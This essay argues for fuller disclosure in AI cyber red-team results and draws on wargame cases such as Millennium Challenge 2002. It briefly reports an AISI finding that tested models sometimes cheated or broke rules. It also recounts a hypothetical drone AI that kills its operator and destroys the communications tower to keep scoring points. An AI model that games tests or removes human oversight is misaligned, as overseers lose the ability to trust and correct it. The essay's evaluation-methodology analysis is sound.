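# Reporting standards for AI red-team results: what to disclose so that tests of attack capability are not misread

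## What AI attack tests measure and how their results reach the public

In an attack-capability test, testers ask an AI system to carry out an attack, usually on a computer network, to find out what the system can do. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and specialist contractors run them too. Many publish their findings, often under the name "red-teaming". The published result tends to be a short figure, such as three successes in ten attempts. A reader cannot tell what it means without knowing how hard the network was to attack, what the model started with, what the attempts cost and who decided that they had succeeded.

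### Where red-teaming comes from

A red team is the side in an exercise that plays the attacker or opponent. The name comes from American Cold War wargames, in which a red team stood in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. Millennium Challenge 2002, also a wargame, is the best-known case of a result that depended on the organisers' rulings. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces the mindset further back, to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, and also to the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles.

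Computer security adopted red-teaming and made it a profession, partly by hiring hackers whom companies had once threatened. A security red team attacks its client's systems with permission. It tests staff and procedures as well as software, so its scope is broader than that of a penetration test. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that the purpose is to help defenders, and that mature teams work under formal rules of engagement. They find such procedures largely missing from AI red-teaming.

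In AI, "red-teaming" now covers both attack-capability tests, in which the model is the attacker, and safeguard tests, in which testers try to make a protected AI system produce what it should refuse. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a model to do. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. This definition closely fits safeguard tests, but it covers attack-capability tests only through the last item on its list of flaws, risks from misuse.

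Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and reported that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which is testing a system to learn what it can do. One security professional told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when people apply the term "red-teaming" to work on fairness or ethics.

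### The main forms of attack-capability test

Testers count runs, each of which is one complete attempt by a model at a task. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so every score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". It is easy to mark because the string is either right or wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model had solved before April 2025. These puzzles test one skill at a time and soon become too easy for new models. David Slater, co-founder of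 the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company had written off the public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven unfinished runs stopped at about step 18 on average. A range can show whether a model can carry out a long plan and recover from mistakes, but only on the network its designers built. AISI described its ranges at that time as chains of vulnerabilities that begin after the attacker has gained access to the network.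 *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is designed differently and includes host defences that the model has to get past.

Exploit-writing benchmarks give the model a known flaw and test whether it can write code that takes advantage of it, so they don't measure whether the model could have found the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats this distinction between finding and exploiting flaws as central. The design of a benchmark also affects what its scores mean. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, leaves standard protections on and gives partial credit on a ladder of 16 capabilities. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws, turns the protections off and counts only full control over what code the machine runs. Its developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of those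 flaws allow such control, so a model scoring 60% might have solved almost all the flaws that can be solved.

Searches for flaws in real software are closer to actual attacks, but there is no known list of flaws to score the results against. Epoch AI found that in April 2026, after Anthropic had given companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. In May they recorded 262% more. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort. More searching finds more flaws with any model, so the counts alone cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effect of more searching. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

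In the remaining form of test, researchers set an attack task for people with and without the model, and the difference between the two groups' results is the "uplift". According to CSET, uplift depends on how expert the people already are, how they choose to use the model, and what network they are attacking. A large uplift for beginners may be very weak evidence of how much the model helps professionals.

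The same model can look quite different depending on the type of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, compares results from three test suites. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-skill tasks at least once. In scenarios that required a complete attack, its average success rate was 59%. On the suite that used real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top tier. All of these figures are correct, so someone who wanted to alarm or reassure readers could do so by choosing which ones to quote.

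### Three claims that people run together

People use the same red-team result to support three different claims: that the model can carry out an attack under test conditions, that the publicly available model will carry it out, and that real targets are at risk.

The April test directly supports the claim about test conditions, since AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access, and watched it take over the network three times. Failing a test is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment), but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks. Later testing supported that caution. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model)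 solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

Whether the public's model will do the same depends on which version people can use and its safeguards. Testers often switch safeguards off, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. For that reason, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warned that its December results do not reflect public deployment. Testing with safeguards on would help show what the public model will do, and CSET has suggested running guarded and unguarded versions side by side. Results can also be misread when different versions share a name. Epoch AI pointed out that two models were called Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The 3-in-10 result came from the weaker version, so it understated the ability of the model those partners already had.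 The general public could use neither version.

The danger a model poses depends on the systems it attacks. AISI's conclusion in April covered "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems to which an attacker already had access. Its ranges had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In July, Slater told Axios that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Harder ranges have since narrowed the gap between tests and real environments, but closing it would also require information that no range provides, such as how many companies run networks like the simulated one and whether attackers have the model, the money and a way in.

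### From log to headline

A test's logs are its fullest record, showing the commands the model issued, the replies it got, the time and the cost. When testers reduce a log to the word "solved", they leave out how the model solved the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which all five models examined sometimes took shortcuts or did things that the rules expressly prohibited. Counting such runs as successes overstates skill at the intended task, but excluding them may hide resourcefulness that would help a real attacker.

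A technical report usually describes the set-up and scoring but averages the individual runs. A blog post then includes only part of the report. AISI's April post chose what to include fairly well. It reported the number of runs, the limit of 100 million tokens per run (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and the lack of defenders, and left the detailed description of the network to a separate paper.

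Headlines have room for perhaps one qualification. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included "weakly defended" but left the seven failed attempts to the summary below. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* at least signaled that limits exist. A month later, The Decoder published *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, about simulations from the British agency. "All" meant two ranges, and the model had failed one of them in most of its attempts. Headlines also omit qualifications about speed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put the fastest run in the headline and the median of 15.4 hours in the body.

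Accounts further from the source can mistake a test of attack capability for a test of defences, which is easy to do when one word covers both. *UK AI Safety Institute Flags Security Concerns in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Model* (crypto.jobs, 2026) reported that the institute had identified potential vulnerabilities in the model itself. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos passes UK AI Safety Institute cyberattack simulations*, an entry on the aggregator PulseAugur, presented the later result as a benchmark for "AI model resilience against cyber threats".

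Commentators also drew broader conclusions than the result supported. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read the April post as support for Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities, and repeated Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must now spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend using them. The argument may be right, but it rested on a curve showing that models got further through an undefended range when they had more tokens, which did not measure the economics of reviewing code.

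Policy communications often reduce a test result to a comparison. In a letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, two UK ministers said AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), *AI cyber threats*, as quoted by Rowe in *Ministers on AI threats*). About a week later, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation and called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said AISI had "tested Mythos" and moved straight on to its work with companies.

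Losing these details did little harm to the ministers' main request, that boards discuss cyber risk, because that advice is sound whether the figure is 3 in 10 or 10 in 10. The loss would do more harm in a decision about whether to restrict a model, or whether well-defended hospitals and power companies need emergency help, because those details would settle the question.

### What one sentence leaves out

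A developer could announce that "the model broke into a company network" after either of these two hypothetical tests. In the first, testers give the model an employee's password and place it inside a network of five machines, with a deliberately built-in route to the main server and no defenders. An engineer restarts the model whenever it stalls. It reaches the server once in fifty runs, and the developer's own staff count that as a break-in. In the second, the model starts from the open internet with no password, faces a staffed security team, and works without help. It takes full control in nine runs out of ten, and an outside referee confirms this from the logs.

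These tests differ in their rules, resources, access and adjudication (deciding what an action caused and whether it counts as success). Checklists for AI evaluations, such as STREAM and audit cards, already cover some of these details.

| Group | Questions the sentence leaves open | The Last Ones, April 2026, as AISI described it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What was on the network? Did anyone defend it? Did setting off an alarm cost the model anything? | A simulated corporate network with no active defenders and no penalty for alarms |
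| Resources | How many runs were there? How much time, money and human help did each one use? | 10 runs, each with up to 100 million tokens |
| Access | Where did the model start, and with what passwords or knowledge? Which version was it, and were its safeguards on? What could the testers see? | Mythos Preview, starting with access to the network |
| Adjudication | What counted as breaking in? Who decided, and from what evidence? | All 32 steps, ending in full takeover of the network |

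An answer in one group can change the meaning of an answer in another. For example, ten successes in ten runs are poor evidence of danger if the testers supplied an administrator's password. A defender might have reason to worry about even one success in fifty if attackers can keep trying without getting caught before one attempt works.

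## Wargame results that were altered, leaked or misread

Wargamers had trouble with unexplained results long before AI testers did. Organisers changed some results during play, officials leaked others, and journalists used others to make claims that the games could not support. Millennium Challenge 2002 is unusually well documented because the general who led its red team and the command that ran it both wrote accounts of it.

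### What Millennium Challenge was for

US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the wargame Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on orders from Congress. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that it cost $250 million over two years and involved 13,500 service members. Much of the fighting took place in 42 networked computer simulations, while real troops, ships and aircraft carried out some of the operations at nine sites in the United States. In the scenario, set in 2007, a US task force (Blue) confronted a rogue general in a Persian Gulf country widely understood to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general and commanded the opposing force (Red).

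U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to know whether a US force could win quickly by planning in new ways, which it listed in its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. "Effects-based operations" combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure to change what an enemy does. In an "operational net assessment", planners pool intelligence about the enemy's whole society and try to predict how the enemy will react to each move. A "standing joint force headquarters" is a permanent team of planners who can join any commander at short notice.

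The planning documents left little room for these methods to fail. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a memo to the command's leaders, Van Riper (2002) quoted an analysis plan that defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the central concept, with no mention of rejection. General William Kernan, who headed the command, nevertheless told reporters on 18 July that Red could win and that the exercise was free play, meaning that each side would choose its own actions and nobody would fix the outcome in advance.

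That promise mattered to Van Riper because of an earlier game, Unified Vision 2001. According to Zenko, the organisers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The organisers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the game had supported effects-based operations. If it had disclosed the assumption in the same report, Congress could have seen that the organisers had decided this result themselves. Disclosure could not have shown whether such sensors would ever work.

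### The strike on the Blue fleet

Early in Millennium Challenge, Blue sent Red an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper wrote in his memo that he did not wait because the US government had announced that it might attack threatening countries first, his two attempts to open talks had failed, and a second group of amphibious ships was coming through the strait. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. Van Riper later said the attack was over in five or perhaps ten minutes.

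Zenko counts 19 sunk ships, including the aircraft carrier, as does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The Guardian put the number at 16, according to a reader who quoted it in a comment under Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the fleet ship by ship and judged that Red had destroyed major warships and amphibious ships. The control cell, the organisers who set a wargame's rules and decide outcomes, ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them of either type. According to Van Riper, it based its numbers on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. The four losses therefore reflected how many ships Blue could lose without disrupting the schedule, and they did not show what the missiles would have done.

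The higher count also had problems. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing on 17 September, Kernan described two faults in the simulation. The real ships had to keep to narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the virtual ships to match. This put the virtual ships within sight of the enemy's shore, when the navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The virtual ships' self-defence systems had also begun attacking civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched them off.

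Van Riper himself reported another fault, which was that some of Blue's missiles could not shoot down Red's air-launched missiles. When the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off the list of losses, so this fault explains very little of the damage. The correction did not adjust for the fleet's position or the defences that the organisers had turned off.

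Some critics accuse Van Riper of cheating. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) gives three conflicting versions of the attack, including a claim by the naval analyst Stuart Slade that Red invented forces and put missiles on boats too small to carry them. Van Riper's memo, by contrast, says that Red had to justify every capability it asked for and that the standard seemed high. A log of each side's approved forces and their positions at the moment of the attack would probably settle the dispute, but none has appeared in the public debate.

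Whatever the right number of ships is, the finding that operational net assessment failed to warn Blue of the attack holds up. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, said that it had obviously failed. He told reporters at the September briefing that he had seen the attack coming while Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, did suspect it, but he relied on experience and on talking to other commanders. An intelligence summary dated 15 July had even reported that Red seemed to be practising a coordinated missile attack on an important American ship.

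### How the controllers took over Red's play

Kernan had the control cell refloat the ships so that the landing could go ahead, one of many interventions. In his memo, Van Riper listed the restrictions on Red and rated how much each would harm the assessment of the concepts.

| When | What the controllers did | The reason they gave | Harm to the assessment, in Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
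| Before the start | Let Blue's forces reach the Gulf without Red attacks on the way | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| From the start | Barred Red from starting significant attacks at night | Too few Blue staff and simulation operators | Significant |
| First two days | Stopped Red from blurring the link between its general and its government | Too few Blue officials to deal with it | Significant |
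| From 29 July | Gave Red's staff orders that replaced Van Riper's | Blue was not ready for the landing, and the simulation had to match live events | Very significant |
| 29 July | Refused Red the use of nerve agent | It did not fit the Red general's character | Significant |
| 5 August | Told Red to surrender two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate |

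"Night" ran from 21:00 to 09:00, half of every day. At first Red could attack during those hours only in response to Blue's actions. On 28 July the controllers also forbade Red's ships to move at night and ruled out submarine attacks. On 29 July they let both sides move, but wrote that Red's land forces "will not initiate combat but Blue may". Zenko describes a more even rule, under which neither side could attack at night. The command admitted in its final report that the changes had caused confusion and might have given Blue an advantage.

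The most serious intervention came on the same day. Van Riper told the Army Times, in a story that Fabius Maximus excerpted, that he gave his orders that morning and then found his chief of staff giving the team different ones. Those orders came from the exercise director, who was the chief of staff's boss outside the exercise. Van Riper told his team to obey the chief of staff, gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

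Van Riper copied some of the controllers' messages into his memo. In one, they told Red to switch on its air-defence radars and absorb Blue's expected strikes. If the strikes failed to open a path for the landing, Red was to switch the radars off. In another, the controllers wrote that they were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the balance of forces.

Someone who saw only the outcome could easily have mistaken the effect of these orders for a Blue achievement. *Expeditionary Test*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in November 2002, carried an air force general's report of "major success" for stealth aircraft against an enemy with advanced anti-aircraft missiles. The aircraft may well have performed as he said, but to interpret that success, a reader would need to know which of Red's missile batteries had been free to hide or shoot back.

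Van Riper also disputed Bell's claim that a planned special forces raid on a terrorist group was evidence for operational net assessment. He said the information behind the plan had come straight from the control cell, and staff had linked it to the assessment database afterwards. If he was right, this was worse than restricting Red, which makes a test easier, because the organisers credited a method with a result it had not produced.

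### Why the command intervened

Joint Forces Command had a good reason to refloat the ships. Real soldiers, marines and aircrews were waiting to take part in the landing, and Kernan had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours because the services needed them for operations elsewhere. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* quotes General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking whether a player killed on the first day should sit idle for 13 days or come back to life and contribute to the experiment for 13 more.

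At the September briefing, Kernan also argued that Van Riper had misunderstood the event. He said an exercise lets troops practise methods they already know, whereas an experiment tests an idea, and its organisers may have to force a situation to see how the idea works. He gave the example of a raid that Blue would have preferred to delay. The controllers made Blue go ahead because they cared more about seeing how quickly the commanders could plan it than about who won.

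CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* sorts the artificial features of exercises by whether they come from simulating combat, pursuing a particular goal, or players' gamesmanship. In Millennium Challenge, the misplaced ships were of the first kind, and the landing that had to happen on time was of the second. A real enemy would not have known when the aircraft had to leave, and Kernan also hinted at gamesmanship when he said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things".

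All this justifies continuing the exercise, but not concluding that the new methods had beaten a capable enemy, because from 29 July the enemy's commander was no longer making the decisions. Kernan told reporters that he wished he had not used the words "free play". In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command conceded that controllers had limited Red's play "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory".

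Officials also gave inconsistent reasons for refusing to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. On 29 July the exercise director told him that using nerve agent did not suit the character he was playing. On 1 August the controllers refused again, this time because Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise. In September Kernan told reporters that the troops could not have waited for contaminated ground to clear. All of these reasons may have been genuine, but they have different implications. Leaving out chemical weapons made the game more realistic if they were out of character, but if the reason was a lack of time, it spared Blue a problem that it might have faced in a war.

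### How a scripted win became a "validated" concept

After the exercise, the command's deputy commander said the concepts had been "validated", according to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015). Anderson had been on the red team. The trade magazine SIGNAL also reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new ways of fighting.

Kernan was much more careful at the September briefing. He said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment were not. *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006) recounts that on 30 October the command recommended that the military "invest now" in the standing headquarters. The evidence for that idea was better because much of it did not depend on how Red played. Bell's staff had replaced another headquarters with less than two weeks' notice,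 and Kernan said that the permanent team had let them do in days what used to take weeks or months.

Readers most needed a list of the controllers' interventions, with the reason for each and the result before and after it. With that list, they could have accepted the refloating, kept the finding about the standing headquarters and rejected the claim that effects-based operations had worked against a determined enemy. Anderson and Dilegge say that the control cell promised Red it would note the overturned results in the analysis, but failed to do so. The final report did describe Red's surprise attack, but Jones found that it called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Yanoschik, writing from a US Army experimentation centre, accepts that people must sometimes overrule a simulation, but warns that doing so without clear procedures makes participants lose confidence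 in it.

Secrecy made matters worse for everyone, including the command, whose 752-page report stayed out of public view for years. Van Riper's memo took longer to come out. Jones asked for it in 2013 and received a partly redacted copy eleven years later (National Security Archive, 2024). In the meantime, the public mostly heard Van Riper's side, through a leaked email, the Army Times and a bestselling book. A former member of the command's experiments staff complained in a comment on Fabius Maximus that restricting the findings had kept the command from answering convincingly.

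Disclosure would not have settled whether a real fleet would have sunk. The organisers would have had to repeat the attack with the ships in their normal positions and their defences on. Disclosure also does not guarantee that people will use what they learn. Kernan explained the simulation's faults to the press within five weeks of the exercise, yet the simpler story of the general who sank the fleet is still popular. Old Salt Blog's *Trump's War on Iraq* retold it in connection with the US and Israeli attack on Iran, although it added that the navy had spent two decades preparing for such tactics.

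According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in a Japanese wargame held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. This offended the officers who had planned the battle, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to please them. Such a problem is harder to solve through fuller reporting, because the officers already knew the original result.

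### RAND's 60 hours

A result can also mislead people without being altered. In 2014 and 2015, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a series of games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson reported in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016) that Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 60 hours in every game.

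"Russia could conquer the Baltics in 60 hours" misstates this result, because forces that have reached the edge of a capital do not yet control the country. The 60 hours were also the slowest Russian advance in the series, so a reader who takes them for an average will think NATO did better than it did. The figure applied to the forces NATO had in place at the time. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, could prevent such a rapid defeat if they had proper support and were ready when the fighting began.

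Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, responded to the study in War on the Rocks in 2016. His main objection was to the scenario, a quick Russian grab for the Baltic states, rather than to the speed of the Russian advance. He thought a Russian government willing to attack NATO would prepare for a much larger war, so a force designed to stop the quick grab might be the wrong one to buy.

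The most useful addition would have been a limits statement, a sentence beside the headline result about what the test does not show. RAND could have written that the games assumed an invasion and did not estimate how likely one was. A table of the time from each game would also have helped by showing how much the outcome depended on the players' choices. But RAND had already put "outskirts" and "longest" in the same sentence as the number, and people who left those words out when repeating it would probably have left out other qualifiers too. More detail about the games would not have settled Kofman's objection either, because he and RAND disagreed about what Russia would want to do.

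### A leaked exercise about Iran

In March 2012, Mark Mazzetti and Thom Shanker of the New York Times reported what unnamed officials had told them about Internal Look, a classified exercise at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. In the exercise, Israel attacked Iran, Iranian missiles hit an American warship and killed about 200 people, and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. The officials said the exercise had strengthened fears that an Israeli strike would draw the United States into a regional war.

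The exercise was meant to test how well military staffs in different places communicated and worked together, and the officials stressed that a real conflict could turn out differently. Mazzetti and Shanker reported both points, but the 200 deaths are much easier to remember and repeat.

Readers can't interpret those deaths without knowing whether the organisers scripted the missile hit on the ship. Organisers often write events into an exercise in advance to give the staff something to respond to, and Millennium Challenge had a "master scenario events list" for this purpose. If the organisers of Internal Look scripted the strike, the deaths were part of the scenario they wrote and are not evidence about what Iran would do. If someone playing Iran chose to attack and a model then calculated the damage, the deaths were a result of play, though from only one game.

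A reporting standard could have done little about this, because Central Command did not publish the result. People who leak a game choose which parts to pass on, and they may hope to influence a decision, such as whether to attack Iran, which American and Israeli leaders were openly discussing in early 2012. Organisers can put the game's purpose and limits on the same page as the outcome, so that anyone who leaks the page includes them, but this doesn't help when someone leaks the outcome in conversation.

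### The drone test that nobody ran

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. In his account, the drone earned points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator because the operator was preventing it from earning points. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send it orders.

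The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society, "We've never run that experiment," and its updated summary said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

The summary left out the most basic disclosure, the number of runs, which was zero. It also did not name the software or give a date for the test. A journalist who asked for any of these details could have stopped the story before it spread. The detail the summary did include, such as the second attempt with the tower, probably made the story more convincing, because people expect an invented example to be simpler.

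Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He had a point, since a system that gains points only by destroying targets can score more by removing whatever stands in its way. But a thought experiment can show only what follows from its assumptions. A test could have shown whether an actual system finds this strategy, how often it does so and whether ordinary training prevents it. Readers could learn from the correction that they had no such evidence, but not how worried to be about the idea.

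### The CSIS games on Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, was more open. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham reported on a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that they ran 24 times. In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

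The three researchers explained how the game decided combat and which assumptions they changed between games. For instance, they varied whether a long-range American missile could hit ships at sea. They also tried a version in which Taiwan fought alone, and China won. A reader who doubts an assumption can check what happened when it changed. Millennium Challenge, by contrast, was a single game, and outsiders waited years to learn what the controllers had done to it.

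Openness also made the result easier to report accurately. CNN's headline on the study included both the failure of the invasion and the huge losses, so even people who read only the headline saw the main qualification.

The 24 published games all relied on the same basic model of combat, so if the designers overestimated how often missiles hit their targets, every game would have repeated the mistake. Repeated runs of an AI model on a single cyber range have the same weakness. The designers also decided which assumptions to vary and how often to play each version, so the share of games that China lost is not the probability that it would lose a war. They left out the use of nuclear weapons and did not try to predict whether China would invade.

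## Disclosures already asked for in wargaming and in AI evaluation

Two years after Millennium Challenge 2002, wargame designers at the US Naval War College and at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, wrote a guide to how wargames fail. They meant it for designers, but anyone interpreting a result needs answers to many of the same questions. AI researchers have since written checklists for reporting tests of AI models. These are more precise than the wargame guide about scoring and model settings, but contain much less about the conditions in which an attack takes place.

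### Taking a wargame apart

The guide grew out of an unpublished essay in which Robert Rubel of the Naval War College described five ways the armed forces misuse wargames. His colleague Stephen Downes-Martin expanded the list, and further discussion brought it to 21 entries. The group had compiled the list by remembering games that went wrong and wanted something more systematic, so *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) divided a game into ten elements and looked for failures in each: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and audience.

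They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided that a game could meet them. The most relevant failure related to objectives is that the organisers settle the outcome in advance, intentionally or not. In such a game, a player who tries to win breaks the game, much as Van Riper did when he sank the fleet.

A scenario fails when it rules out realistic choices without a reason tied to its objectives. For example, leaving defenders out of a cyber range is reasonable in a test of whether a model can plan a long attack, but not in a test of whether it could get past a bank's security staff. Readers therefore need to know the objective to judge the scenario.

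The database contains the figures for each side's forces, and the models are the tables or programs that convert players' decisions into outcomes. Rubel gave an example of an outdated figure in a program. The college was using a RAND computer simulation to decide outcomes in a large student game, and the officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about the results. Staff eventually discovered that the program made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night. Programmers had apparently chosen that figure some years before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived, and nobody had changed it while updating the rest of the simulation. The officers knew what their aircraft could do, so they would probably have spotted the mistake quickly in a list of assumptions. Designers of a cyber range could make a similar mistake by reusing machines with flaws that most real companies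 have since fixed.

The rules may also reward a player for understanding the software instead of the war. One naval officer playing NAVTAG, a computerised training game, left his radars off until the game switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were coming, so he turned on the radars and fired at the missiles. Someone who saw only the score would have thought he had excellent timing. AISI found that AI models take shortcuts too.

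A wargame's infrastructure matters when it stands in for something else, such as when a local network at the college represents a global one. If the local network is more reliable, the game can't show whether commanders would cope with a bad connection. Every cyber range likewise stands in for a real network.

Controllers can distort a wargame by telling players too little. Rubel described umpires who told Blue's commander what share of his force he had lost but not why, because they were short of time or did not know themselves. The commander then made worse decisions than he could have with proper information, and an analyst might mistake those decisions for evidence about how commanders behave. An AI model can fail for much the same reason if its scaffold does not pass on error messages from its tools.

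The failures of analysis are the closest to failures of reporting. One is to announce that a game "validated the concept", as Joint Forces Command's deputy commander did after Millennium Challenge. Another is the undocumented "hand wave", in which an umpire allows something that breaks the rules or that nobody has shown to be possible. Rubel accepted that hand waves are sometimes justified, as in games about weapons that don't exist yet. He wanted the game's director to make umpires record their major assumptions, so that analysts could trace each outcome back to them and decide whether to rely on it. He also complained that organisers skip stretches of time to reach the phase they care about, so umpires must assume what the players would have decided in between. He thought reports rarely, if ever, acknowledged this.

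Officers in a wargame may avoid a move that goes against the norms of their own service, and they may behave differently if they know who will read the report. Most professional military games therefore have a policy of not attributing remarks to individual players. Disclosure can make participants act less freely, and a reporting standard for AI tests would have to allow for this where people take part, as they do in uplift studies.

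Weuve and colleagues based all this on their own experience and called it the beginning of a discussion. Some of it does not carry over to AI. They argue that a wargame can raise issues but cannot teach lessons, and that analysing one is more like writing history than doing science. But testers can run an AI model on the same range a hundred times and keep a full log, so its success rate is evidence in a way that the result of a single wargame is not. For AI tests, the wargamers' questions are most useful for finding unrealistic conditions that every run shares.

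### The people around the game

A designer could follow the whole guide and still produce a misleading report if powerful people wanted one. Downes-Martin distinguishes the wargame itself, which he calls the inner game, from an outer game among everyone with a stake in the decision the wargame will inform. These people include the sponsor, the designer's superiors and the senior officers who come to play. They try to influence the decision by shaping how others design, play, analyse and report the wargame.

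He later chaired a working group that looked at deliberately deceptive games. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, suggested that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and leads to a bad decision. They took three risk factors from the physicist David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. They found all three in wargaming, but added that risk factors do not prove deception. Their remedies include having an independent board review everything from the objectives to the analysis, and having sponsors play Red instead of playing Blue or adjudicating.

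The same risk factors can arise when a company tests its own AI model shortly before release. Staff may expect a particular result and be working to a deadline, and outsiders can't repeat a test run on a private range. A published log of the model's commands would not reveal these factors, so readers would also need to know who designed and judged the test and what they stood to gain.

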